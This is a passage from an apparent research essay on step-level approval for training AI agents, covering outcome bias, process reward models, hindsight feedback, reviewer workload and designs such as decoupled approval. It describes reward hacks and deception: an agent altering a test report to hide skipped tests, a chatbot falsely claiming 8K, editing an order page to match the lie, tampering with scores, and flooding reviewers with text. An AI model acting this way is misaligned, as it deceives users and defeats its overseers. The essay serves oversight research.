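Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student rated this decision twice, some way apart in the questionnaire, once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and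 −0.05 after the death. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a good result than after a bad one, even though the researchers had reminded the students to judge the decision itself and the thinking behind it.

They asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

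The students may have suspected that the physician knew something the questionnaire left out. Another experiment therefore used gambles in which the odds were stated and a fair roulette wheel decided the result. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 people rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated a choice higher when the rejected option turned out badly, so showing an approver what the alternatives would have led to can also bias the score.

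Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 adults after registering their hypotheses. Each person now saw only one result, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. The effect was larger than in the original. Ratings were 1.10 standard deviations higher after success than after failure when the physician had decided, and 0.77 higher when the patient had. Most participants thought that the outcome *should* count. Among the 44 who thought it shouldn't, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Neither study included people who learned no result, so we can't tell how much success raises a rating and how much failure lowers it. This matters little for training, which depends on how one step scores against another.

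Knowing the outcome also changes experts' judgements. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was clear in 15 of the 21 pairs.

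Doctors who supervise trainees have a job closer to that of a step approver. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded trainees' diagnoses from 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung, which is a mistake whatever the outcome. For each case, supervisors saw either a version in which the patient recovers or one in which the missed diagnosis does harm. Mistakes received an average grade of 6.26, a pass, when the patient recovered and 5.25, a fail, when the patient was harmed.

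The supervisors also wrote more criticism when the patient came to harm, averaging 2.35 negative points compared with 1.80 otherwise. Yet about 97% of their comments concerned the trainee's process, not the result, and writing the comments didn't change their scores. The comments on a single case would seldom have mentioned the outcome, although it had affected both the comments and the score. Asking an approver to justify each score is therefore unlikely to remove the bias, and a single justification may not reveal it.

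The scales differ, so the last column below divides each effect by the full length of its scale. That gives a rough value for $w$ if approval and results both run from 0 to 1.

| Judges | What they rated | Good result minus bad result | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students (Baron and Hershey) | Medical decisions | 0.70 of 6 points | 12% |
| 40 people (Baron and Hershey) | Gambles with known odds | 9.9 of 60 points | 17% |
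| 29 people who said outcomes shouldn't count (Baron and Hershey) | Medical decisions | 2.9 of 60 points | 5% |
| 692 adults (Aiyer and colleagues) | The bypass decision | 1.1 of 6 points | 18% |
| 62 supervisors (van Sassen and colleagues) | Trainees' diagnoses | 1.0 of 9 points | 11% |

The effects in the table are much smaller than the one in the test-suite example, where the clean report lifted the score for the alteration from 0.2 to 0.9. A shift of 0.18 wouldn't have reversed the choice there, where the honest step led by 0.4, or in the programming task, where thorough tests led by 0.2. But it would reverse closer choices, and an agent that tries many variations of a hack is likely to find some that the approver only slightly dislikes.

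The weight could also be much larger in practice. The people in most of these experiments had all the relevant facts, so they could learn nothing about the decision from the result. An approver of an AI agent often lacks facts that the agent has. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results makes sense when the decision-maker knows far more than the judge, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. But an agent with a motive to mislead the approver about a step has the same motive to produce a misleading result, which weakens this argument for showing results to the approver of a capable agent.

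### AI judges

The obvious test is to have an AI judge score the same steps with and without the final answer in view, but published work mostly tests related things. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a bias in which a judge overlooks bad logic because the conclusion is right. In its example, a solution correctly says that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, but gives the wrong reason, that 3.8 has fewer digits.

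*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a score from an earlier evaluation influences a judge's new score if it stays in the judge's context. Neither an explicit warning nor asking the model to reason first reduced the effect, though this was tested on only one combination of model and task. An approver who reads the history may well see the scores for earlier steps, and a warning about them may not help.

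Letting the judge check the facts doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), the judge could inspect the agent's environment. In one case, an agent had moved a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But the researchers had also given the judge a false note, supposedly from an expert pre-screening. The judge deferred to the note and failed the run, scoring it 0.70, compared with 0.99 from a judge that never saw the note.

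These studies show that seeing a verdict can sway AI judges even when they have better evidence. The verdicts were an old score and an expert's note, though, not outcomes. A passing test result would probably sway them too, but how much is unclear.

### How results get in without anyone showing them

An approver who can't see how the current attempt ends can still be influenced by results, because approvers remember earlier attempts. Paul Christiano raised this in an exchange with the researcher Wei Dai. An approver sometimes expects an action to turn out well only because similar actions did before. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out, but that it brings back the risks of hindsight even if the approver never sees the current action's result.

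Dai replied that people who make their own decisions run the same risk. Suppose someone defending a computer network has an imperfect attack detector. They try various changes, and one happens to make the detector miss attacks. If they go by what worked before, they will make that change again. With made-up numbers, suppose the detector normally reports eight attacks a week. A real repair cuts that to four, and the change that blinds the detector cuts it to zero. The blinding change then looks better than the repair in the defender's records, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone.

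MONA's guarantee still holds for a single attempt, because the approver's opinion was formed before the step, so the step's result can't affect its own reward. But by the twentieth attempt, that opinion reflects the results of the first nineteen. A hack can spread this way without the agent planning to influence the approver's memory, if it happens a few times, looks successful and is approved more readily afterwards.

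Dai asked why an overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale they don't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that isn't allowed to take them will lose out to one that is. MONA accepts the same loss with Move 37, but the loss extends beyond strokes of genius to ordinary know-how. A programmer may restart a server because restarting usually helps, without knowing why. An approver who rejected every such step would reject a lot of competent work.

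Some approvers that are language models consult past cases too. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of the retrieved cases and their recorded outcomes independently. Strong facts in an old case counted against the new one, which looked weaker by comparison, while a favourable recorded outcome counted in the new case's favour. So a file of past successes could make an approver more lenient even if it contains nothing about the current attempt. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines whether chance outcomes affect an agent's next decision through the lessons that a language model writes down after an event.

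Written guidelines can also reflect how past actions turned out. Organisations tend to revise their rules after something goes wrong, and according to *Investigators are human too*, a paper on patient safety, the recommendations that follow serious incidents usually aim at individuals' behaviour, for example by rewriting policies or retraining staff, instead of at the design of the system. Organisations then have rules against practices that did harm, but not against equally careless ones that happened to turn out well. If a company writes its approver's guidelines this way, they will forbid only the hacks that someone noticed. Giving the reason for a rule reduces this problem. For example, "Don't change how the report counts skipped tests, because that hides gaps" also covers versions of the hack that nobody has seen yet, whereas "don't edit this file" covers only the one that the company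 caught.

### Approvers trained on results

Results affect an approver's judgement most directly when the approver is trained on them. Human approvers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Training one requires many labelled steps, and the cheap way to label a step is to check the result it leads to.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe how they labelled the steps of solutions at Alibaba's Qwen team. A model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the correct answer.

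It is easy to see how this goes wrong. Suppose that the model recovers from a certain mistake 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer is

$$1-0.7^8\approx 0.94,$$

so the mistake nearly always gets labelled as correct. On a very hard problem, a perfectly sound step might lead to the right answer only 5% of the time. The same calculation gives 34%, so the sound step gets labelled as wrong about two times in three. In the test-suite example, altering the report nearly always leads to a clean report, and this method would label it correct nearly every time.

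The team then compared three sources of labels. The first two rows of the table use the same 860,000 solutions and differ only in their labels.

| Source of the step labels | Finding the first mistake (F1 score) | Picking a correct solution out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuations reach the answer | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement of the step | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgement (264,000 samples) | 56.5 | 64.9% |

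The F1 score is high only if the scorer both catches mistakes and accepts correct solutions. The scorer trained on outcomes was the worst at judging steps but, by a small margin, the best at picking solutions with the right answer, so a developer who looked only at the last column would choose it. A majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three scorers and was right 66.2% of the time.

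The difference is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, the mathematical counterpart of a hack that works. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, one on human labels and the other on an existing set of outcome-based labels. Averaged over four sets of problems, the version trained on human labels found the faulty step in 38.2% of such solutions, and the version trained on outcome-based labels found it in 3.8%. Their final scorer, which was the same size, reached 53.9%. They trained it only on solutions where the continuations and a language model agreed about the location of the mistake, so outcomes were only part of the basis for its training data.

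They also looked at which step in a solution each scorer rated lowest. Four publicly available scorers gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The team concluded that these scorers had shifted from judging the process to judging the result, and attributed this to the practice of selecting scorers by how well they pick correct solutions. That seems likely, although a low score on the last step isn't always unfair, since an early mistake usually makes the answer wrong too.

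The Qwen scorers rate each step as it ends, before the answer has appeared, so unlike the anesthesiologists, they don't see the result of the case they are judging. But they have learned from other solutions which kinds of step tend to come before a right answer, much like Dai's network defender. A developer who wants step approval to be independent of outcomes therefore has to check how the approver was trained as well as what it sees.

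### Why developers let the result decide

Many developers deliberately use the result when scoring a solution. *PRISM* (2026) ranks solutions by combining a score for the steps with the verifier's own verdict on the final answer. A solution scores at least 0.5 if the verifier judges its answer correct and below 0.3 if it doesn't, however good or bad the steps look. PRISM chooses between solutions and doesn't train an agent, but training methods use the same idea. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, which rewards a coding model for good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. This stops the model from earning reward for plausible reasoning that produces a faulty program, but it also makes the reward for reasoning depend on the outcome, which MONA is meant to prevent.

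In mathematics and engineering, a right answer is strong evidence that the steps were mostly right. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that only 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) rested on low-quality reasoning. When mistakes are that rare, even a decent process reward model, which scores each step, gives many false warnings. *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, reports that the best such model it tested would rank a correct step above an incorrect one about 82% of the time. Yet three out of four of the model's warnings about solutions with correct answers were false, so a reviewer would be right more often by ignoring them all than by acting on them.

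But such mistakes were rare in models that nobody had trained to exploit the gap between a right answer and sound steps. Once training rewards the right answer regardless of how the model reaches it, faulty steps that produce it should become more common, and the answer becomes weaker evidence that the steps are sound.

Hindsight can produce large gains for agents, as Tan and colleagues found with their after-the-fact critic. A company that gave up a gain that large to prevent hacks it had never observed would be taking a commercial risk, at least on tasks where it trusts the final check.

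### When hindsight makes a model more honest

*RLHS* shows that hindsight, which has so far looked like a profitable source of error, can also make a model more truthful. The researchers trained two small Llama models as chatbots that advise customers. In the main setting, a shop offers three products, and only the chatbot can see a table of their prices and features, so a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, for instance, has to ask. A larger model played the customer, chose a product or none, and compared the service it got from two chatbots. The researchers used its preferences as the training signal.

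The simulated customers gave one group of chatbots this feedback right after the purchase decision, and gave it to the other group only after finding out what they had bought. The researchers scored the customers' actual outcomes as −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

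As the chatbots trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose but their real benefit fell until it was negative. The chatbots had learned to say what made customers feel good about a sale. In one example, no television had 8K, but a chatbot trained this way claimed that two did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people:

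| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the worrying one for anyone who relies on foresight. At the moment of deciding, people liked the misleading chatbot as much as the honest one. (People who bought nothing learned nothing further, so this kind of hindsight wouldn't expose a chatbot that wrongly talked customers out of buying. The average benefit of 0.43 suggests that the chatbot wasn't doing so routinely.)

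In theory, the method works because a customer who predicts the result relies on beliefs the chatbot has just influenced, whereas the simulated result doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. A false claim about 8K can raise the customer's expectations, but it doesn't change the television's resolution. This also explains why hindsight helped here but did harm in the loan task from Farquhar and colleagues. The shop's measure of success was close to what the designers wanted, and the chatbot couldn't tamper with it. In the loan task, the measure itself rewarded using nationality.

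The customers may not have needed *hindsight*, though. The television already lacked 8K when the chatbot said it had it, and an approver with the product table could have marked the claim down then. The experiment compares customers who learned the truth later with customers who didn't know it when they gave feedback, but has no raters who knew it from the start. The improvement may therefore be due as much to better information about the present as to seeing the future. Some advice can't be checked against a table when it is given, because whether it was good depends on things that haven't happened yet.

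Farquhar and colleagues cite the loan experiment as a concrete case of hindsight going wrong. They would rather keep hindsight out of the judgement and deal with single-step hacks like the chatbot's in other ways. One they suggest is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

Protecting against one kind of hack can make the other more likely. In an invented extension of the shop example, the chatbot can also edit the page customers see after they order, and could reword it to make an ordinary television appear to have 8K.

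| What the agent does | Approver predicts the result | Approver waits for the customer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the television has 8K | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Admits that it doesn't | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rewords the order page before the sale | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Leaves the order page alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An approver who only predicts the result is fooled by the false claim but sees no good reason to reword the page. An approver who waits for the rating penalises the false claim as long as the page is accurate, but rewards the rewording, because customers who read the new page are pleased with what they think they bought. Once the page has changed, the false claim earns good ratings again. Judging by the rating therefore replaces a lie that an approver could check against the product table with a two-step scheme in which the agent first changes the evidence to match the lie.

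Whether hindsight is the better choice depends on how much of the evidence the agent can alter. The chatbots in the experiment could only talk, so hindsight was safer for them. An agent that edits files and web pages can often change what people would check to see how its work turned out.

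## What more context costs the reviewer

An approver who needs the history has to read it, and a long run can contain far more text than anyone will read carefully.

### Reading the same steps again

Suppose a trajectory has $T$ steps of $L$ tokens each. An approver who judges every step alone reads $TL$ tokens in total. One who rereads the trajectory up to and including the current step reads $L$ tokens for the first step, $2L$ for the second and $TL$ for the last:

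$$L+2L+\dots+TL=\frac{LT(T+1)}{2}.$$

This grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long takes about four times as much reading. For 200 steps of 1,000 tokens:

| What the approver reads for each judgement | Calculation | Tokens for the run |
|---|---|---|
| The step alone | 200 × 1,000 | 200,000 |
| A 2,000-token summary plus the step | 200 × 3,000 | 600,000 |
| The full history, with ten actions grouped into each step | 10,000 × 20 × 21 / 2 | 2.1 million |
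| The full history | 1,000 × 200 × 201 / 2 | 20.1 million |

(The second row leaves out the work of writing the summaries.)

Caching can make rereading cheaper. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored results of processing that text. The approver then processes each step fresh only once, for a total of 200,000 tokens, and reads the other 19.9 million from the cache. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, the full history costs the equivalent of 2.19 million fresh tokens, about a ninth of the uncached figure. That is still more than the summary design costs, even if none of its tokens are cached. The full history would be cheaper only if cached tokens cost less than about 2% of the fresh price.

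Caching already makes some approvals cheaper. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model can review risky actions in place of a human. It checks each one quickly and reasons about it at length only if the quick check flags it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the two checks read the same text apart from the final instruction, so almost all of the second check's input comes from the cache.

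A person who follows the run from the start can rely on memory instead of rereading earlier steps, and reads 200,000 tokens in all. Someone who joins to judge a single step has to read the run up to and including that step, which averages 100,500 tokens. A company that sent each of the 200 steps to a different person would pay for all 20.1 million tokens of reading.

An agent's work is also hard to follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions, and that current interfaces don't support this. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent operate a screen while its written plan appeared alongside. Eight of them described switching back and forth between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast.

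Converting tokens into hours requires a reading speed for agent logs. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer-science students looked for the decisive mistake in failed runs, which averaged 156 steps and 182,000 characters. They typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run, which is a pace of about 4,600 to 6,100 characters a minute. At that pace, and at the common rule of thumb of four characters to a token, reading the 200-step run once would take 2.2 to 2.9 hours. Reading up to one randomly chosen step to judge it would take a little over an hour on average, and rereading everything before every judgement would take 220 to 290 hours. These estimates are low because the students had AI-written summaries to help them navigate, and they went several times faster than people read ordinary prose, so they must have skimmed.

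### How long experts take and how well they agree

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) report similar times in *TRAIL*. They hired annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging, who took 30 minutes to mark the errors in a research run and 40 minutes for a programming run. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The raw record of a programming run averaged 617,000 tokens. Reading all of it in 40 minutes would mean reading about 15,000 tokens a minute, which nobody can do, so the annotators must have skipped most of it, though much of a raw log is formatting that a person can safely ignore.

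Some researchers use a model to help them review long trajectories. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,000 tokens, which the researchers considered prohibitively slow to read in full without guidance. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers more than 63,000 steps and gives cost as the reason for not annotating them by hand alone. In both projects, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels and people checked them. Pairs of annotators in *Failure as a Process* agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But both members of a pair started from the same proposed labels, which may have made them more likely to agree.

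Annotators who had no draft verdict agreed much less. In *LongRCA Bench*, two people who read the same run chose the same step 40% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people inspected each of 1,373 steps from 50 failed runs, and their kappa for whether a step contained an error was 0.54. These annotators had an advantage over a step approver because they knew the run had failed, but finding the cause of a failure is harder than scoring one step against its alternatives. The times probably apply to step approval better than the agreement rates do.

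### Accuracy on longer runs

Most measurements of how accuracy changes with length concern models. Zhang and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each failed run in a single pass and name the decisive step. It was right 21.4% of the time in runs of 10 to 63 steps and 1.9% in runs of 221 or more. Length alone may not explain the drop, because the longer runs came from a different mix of tasks and offered more steps to choose from. A method that first picked out likely steps and then compared them in detail fell only from 34.8% to 23.6%, so much of the loss seems to come from how a model searches a long record.

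In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges rated whole trajectories, so having more candidate steps can't explain the results. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Judges that compared two trajectories side by side deteriorated most, probably because they had twice as much to read. The judges also often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end of a long series of good steps. A distributed plan leaves a similar record of ordinary-looking steps, so reading the whole history might make an approver more lenient.

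Long runs seem to reduce accuracy less at judging single steps than at finding the first error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found this pattern on the longest quarter of its runs, where frontier models also generally held up better than smaller ones. Still, the judge that Felicia and colleagues tested on coding agents caught 71% of rogue runs early when the runs had 3 to 8 steps, but only 47% when they had 15 to 20. Its early and overall detection rates were both slightly higher when it saw the five preceding steps than when it saw all of them. Felicia and colleagues think irrelevant early steps dilute the signal, but a five-step window would leave out the start of a plan that began six steps earlier.

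Anthropic found a similar effect when it chose what its model approver should see. The approver reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. In a test of only 52 actions, adding these made the approver worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, perhaps because the longer text was harder to read and let the agent argue for its actions. But without them, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

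### What people do with permission requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful person would also approve 97% if that many were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's model approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

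Anthropic was using these results to justify making the model approver the default, and the testers were not protecting their own files. The decline over a session may be partly a selection effect, because people who approve everything immediately get through more requests. But even if fatigue caused the whole decline, 83% of the testers approved the command while they were still fresh. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day and reads each one carefully with one who gets five hundred and rubber-stamps them. Its results on fatigue come from a model, not from observing people. Anthropic's early-session figure suggests the first reviewer would also miss a lot.

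Fewer requests didn't help in a smaller experiment either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved or refused every action, taking about eight seconds on each, and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model approved eight actions and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. These participants took about 12 seconds per request and blocked 54% of the overreaching actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and some of the overreach was mild. For example, 88% of the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

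Many people avoid approval requests altogether. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that experienced users do so more often but also interrupt the agent more. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the run.

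Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so ignorance of the risk isn't a good explanation. A 12-person study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people don't always notice their own lapses, so the true figure may be higher.

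Review can fail partly because the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that requests to run a single command are the most common kind and give the least information, while requests to edit a file often show the proposed changes.

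Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They can see more of where the steps are leading when they review a plan, but they also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better they are at spotting danger when they see a plan.

### Whether the cost is a reason to show less

It's tempting to conclude that if the full history costs a hundred times as much to read, the approver should see only the step. That would follow only if the cheap review still caught what matters. The chance of catching a bad step is

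$$P(\text{catch})=P(\text{reads carefully})\times P(\text{recognizes it}\mid\text{reads carefully}).$$

Here are some invented numbers for the altered report in step 2 of the test-suite example:

| What the approver gets | Reads carefully | Recognizes the problem if so | Catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step alone | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| The full history, for every step | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| The full history, for few enough steps to read half of them properly | 50% | 80% | 40% |

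The first two arrangements are almost equally useless, for different reasons. In the first, the approver doesn't know about the skipped tests, so more careful review can't take the result above 5%. Adding context doesn't help the second, because nobody is reading what is already there. The 5% is made up, but the judge in *LatentRiskBench* that saw only the final action did almost as badly. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action, and that they will rubber-stamp actions if they have to review every one.

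An opponent can also deliberately increase the reviewer's workload. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. Training with one-step credit wouldn't reward an agent for tiring the approver ahead of later steps, but it could still teach the agent to put so much text in the current step that the approver stops reading.

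### Scoring a sample and holding up an agent

In training, the approver doesn't have to score every step. Scoring two steps with their full histories takes about as much effort as scoring all 200 without them. If the trainers pick those two at random and train only on them, the agent learns on average to favour the same choices as if every step had been scored with its full history, but with more noise. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 attempts and alters the test report in 2,000 of them. The approver sees about 20 of the alterations, along with what the agent did before each one, and marks them down.

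Even if people scored only a sample of two steps from each of ten thousand attempts, the work would take more than 22,000 hours at the pace of the *LongRCA Bench* students, so developers would have to leave most of it to a model. A person can read one run from the start and score all 200 steps in under three hours. But those 200 scores include only one judgement of step 2, so they teach the agent less about that step than scores from many different runs would. The person also has to record each score before reading on, because going back to score steps after reading to the end would be hindsight approval.

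Sampling doesn't work when the approver decides whether steps may run. If the approver checked 1% of steps at random, 99 out of 100 altered reports would go through. Every risky step therefore needs an answer before the agent can continue. The delay is small when the approver is a model. The judge that Felicia and colleagues tested took 0.51 seconds with the current step alone and 0.85 seconds with all the preceding ones, though none of those runs was longer than 20 steps. A person who hasn't been following a 200-step run needs more than an hour on average to catch up, while the agent waits. AWS advises setting a time limit, passing the request to someone else when time runs out, and normally blocking the action if nobody answers.

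Users who are already present answer much faster, but they don't read everything. At the students' pace, Yan's participants could have read at most 200 tokens in the eight seconds they spent on each action. That was enough for the short descriptions they saw, but it is only a fifth of a 1,000-token step and leaves no time for the history. A hasty mistake also does more damage in live approval than in training, where one wrong score is averaged with many others, because a wrongly approved command runs at once.

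## Intermediate designs

Approvers need history to recognize a plan spread across many steps, and training needs scores that later results haven't influenced. Nine designs are meant to provide both, at least in part. Some limit what the approver learns about results, some change how much behaviour one score covers, and others supply the history in a form that's quicker to read. One uses different reviewers for looking for such plans and scoring steps.

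### Showing the immediate result

For agents that operate a computer, Shah recommended showing the approver the history and the state just after the action, but nothing later. Seeing that state helps the approver catch simple mistakes, such as a click on the wrong link. The approver's score is the reward for the step.

Theorem 3.1 helps explain why this seemed safe to Shah. Under MONA, the agent already has an incentive to control $s_i$, the state just after its action, because its reward depends on that state. Letting the approver see $s_i$ adds no new path to the causal diagram, but letting them see $s_{i+1}$ does.

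The amount of hindsight the approver gets depends on the size of the step. The natural cut-off for a step's immediate result is the moment before the agent acts again. If the agent sends an email, the approver sees the "message sent" screen but not the reply. If it runs a script overnight, the approver sees everything the script did. For the last step of a run, the immediate result is the final result of the whole task.

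An immediate result can also mislead an approver who lacks the history. In the test-suite example, the state after step 2 contains the clean report. An approver who knows about the skipped tests will see that the report now hides them, but one who doesn't will see no failures and may score the alteration even higher than 0.7.

An approver can't see a step's result before deciding whether to allow it, unless the system can undo the step. A reader of the MONA blog post suggested letting the overseer look at the result and roll the action back if it was a mistake. That would work for an edited file but not for a sent email.

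### Keeping later results from the reviewer

If the approver is a model, trainers can hide later results from it by cutting off the log before them. In both main experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the model that scored the agent's tests or its loan summary never saw the second step. In the loan task, the hack returned when approval came from simulated continuations instead. The design therefore has more direct support than most of the others, but only in two-step tasks.

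Outcomes can influence human reviewers in more ways. People remember how earlier runs ended, and the choice of cases can also reveal the outcome. Suppose a company saves money by sending reviewers steps only from failed runs. Each file stops at the step under review, but the reviewers soon realize that every run failed. Even if they didn't, only steps from failed runs would get scores, so outcomes would still influence training. Picking runs at random, before anyone knows how they ended, avoids both problems.

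The design only removes the influence of knowing the result, which shifted people's ratings by 5% to 18% of the scale in the experiments on outcome bias. It doesn't supply any missing history or make the approver better at forecasting.

### Scoring an action that the agent did not take

An agent can sometimes influence its score without anyone seeing a result, for example by changing the software that records the score. To remedy this, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose that the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one, $a$, and the approver scores the other, $k$. Training then adjusts only the probability of $k$.

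Suppose the agent can press a button that adds 10 points to any score recorded at that step, and that it does so in 20% of attempts. The approver gives pressing the button 0.2 and leaving it alone 0.6. (These numbers are invented.)

| Which action the approver scores | Press the button | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The one the agent took | 0.2 + 10 = 10.2 | 0.6 |
| One drawn independently | 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 | 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 |

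In the bottom row, both scores rise by the average inflation, which is 20% of 10 points. It is the same for both because what the agent did has no connection with what the approver was asked about. In symbols, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the approver's true score and $c_{s'}$ the amount that the new state $s'$ adds to it. The expected push on the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

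The last factor is zero, for the same reason that a bonus for a pleasing history drops out under one-step credit.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world built for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper with their feedback, while the decoupled ones avoided it and still did the task well. The approvals came from a program that knew the right values, so the tests show little about fallible approvers. The method is also easy to get wrong. A version based on Q-learning converged on tampering unless the researchers corrected for the agent asking about some actions more often than others.

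The agent never carries out $k$, so the approver of $k$ usually can't see its outcome. This keeps results out of the score automatically, but trainers who want to show the approver the immediate result have to run $k$ in a copy of the environment. The approver can still see the history, which is the same for both actions.

The proof assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount, and Uesato and colleagues concede that many realistic kinds don't. For example, a planted note saying that company policy is to count skipped tests as passed would raise the score for altering the report but not the score for leaving it alone. Decoupling doesn't help with distributed plans either. An approver who doesn't know about the skipped tests will score altering the report above leaving it alone, 0.7 to 0.6, whether or not the agent has altered it.

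### Larger steps and longer horizons

A designer can also make each score cover more behaviour. For an agent whose smallest actions are single clicks, Shah suggested grouping perhaps 100 of them into one step. The approver then scores the group as a whole and can see how its actions fit together without reading any history.

The drawback is that MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a step, so a group must be small enough that a hack within it can't do unacceptable harm. Farquhar and colleagues think this may be a severe limit for a strongly superhuman agent, and nobody knows in advance what the limit is.

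An approver may also not see everything a large step will do. *Tool Approval* describes how approval works in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models. When the coding agent Codex works by writing a script, Inspect's approval rules cover the command that runs the script but not the calls the script makes to outside tools, so the approver has to work out from the code what those calls will do.

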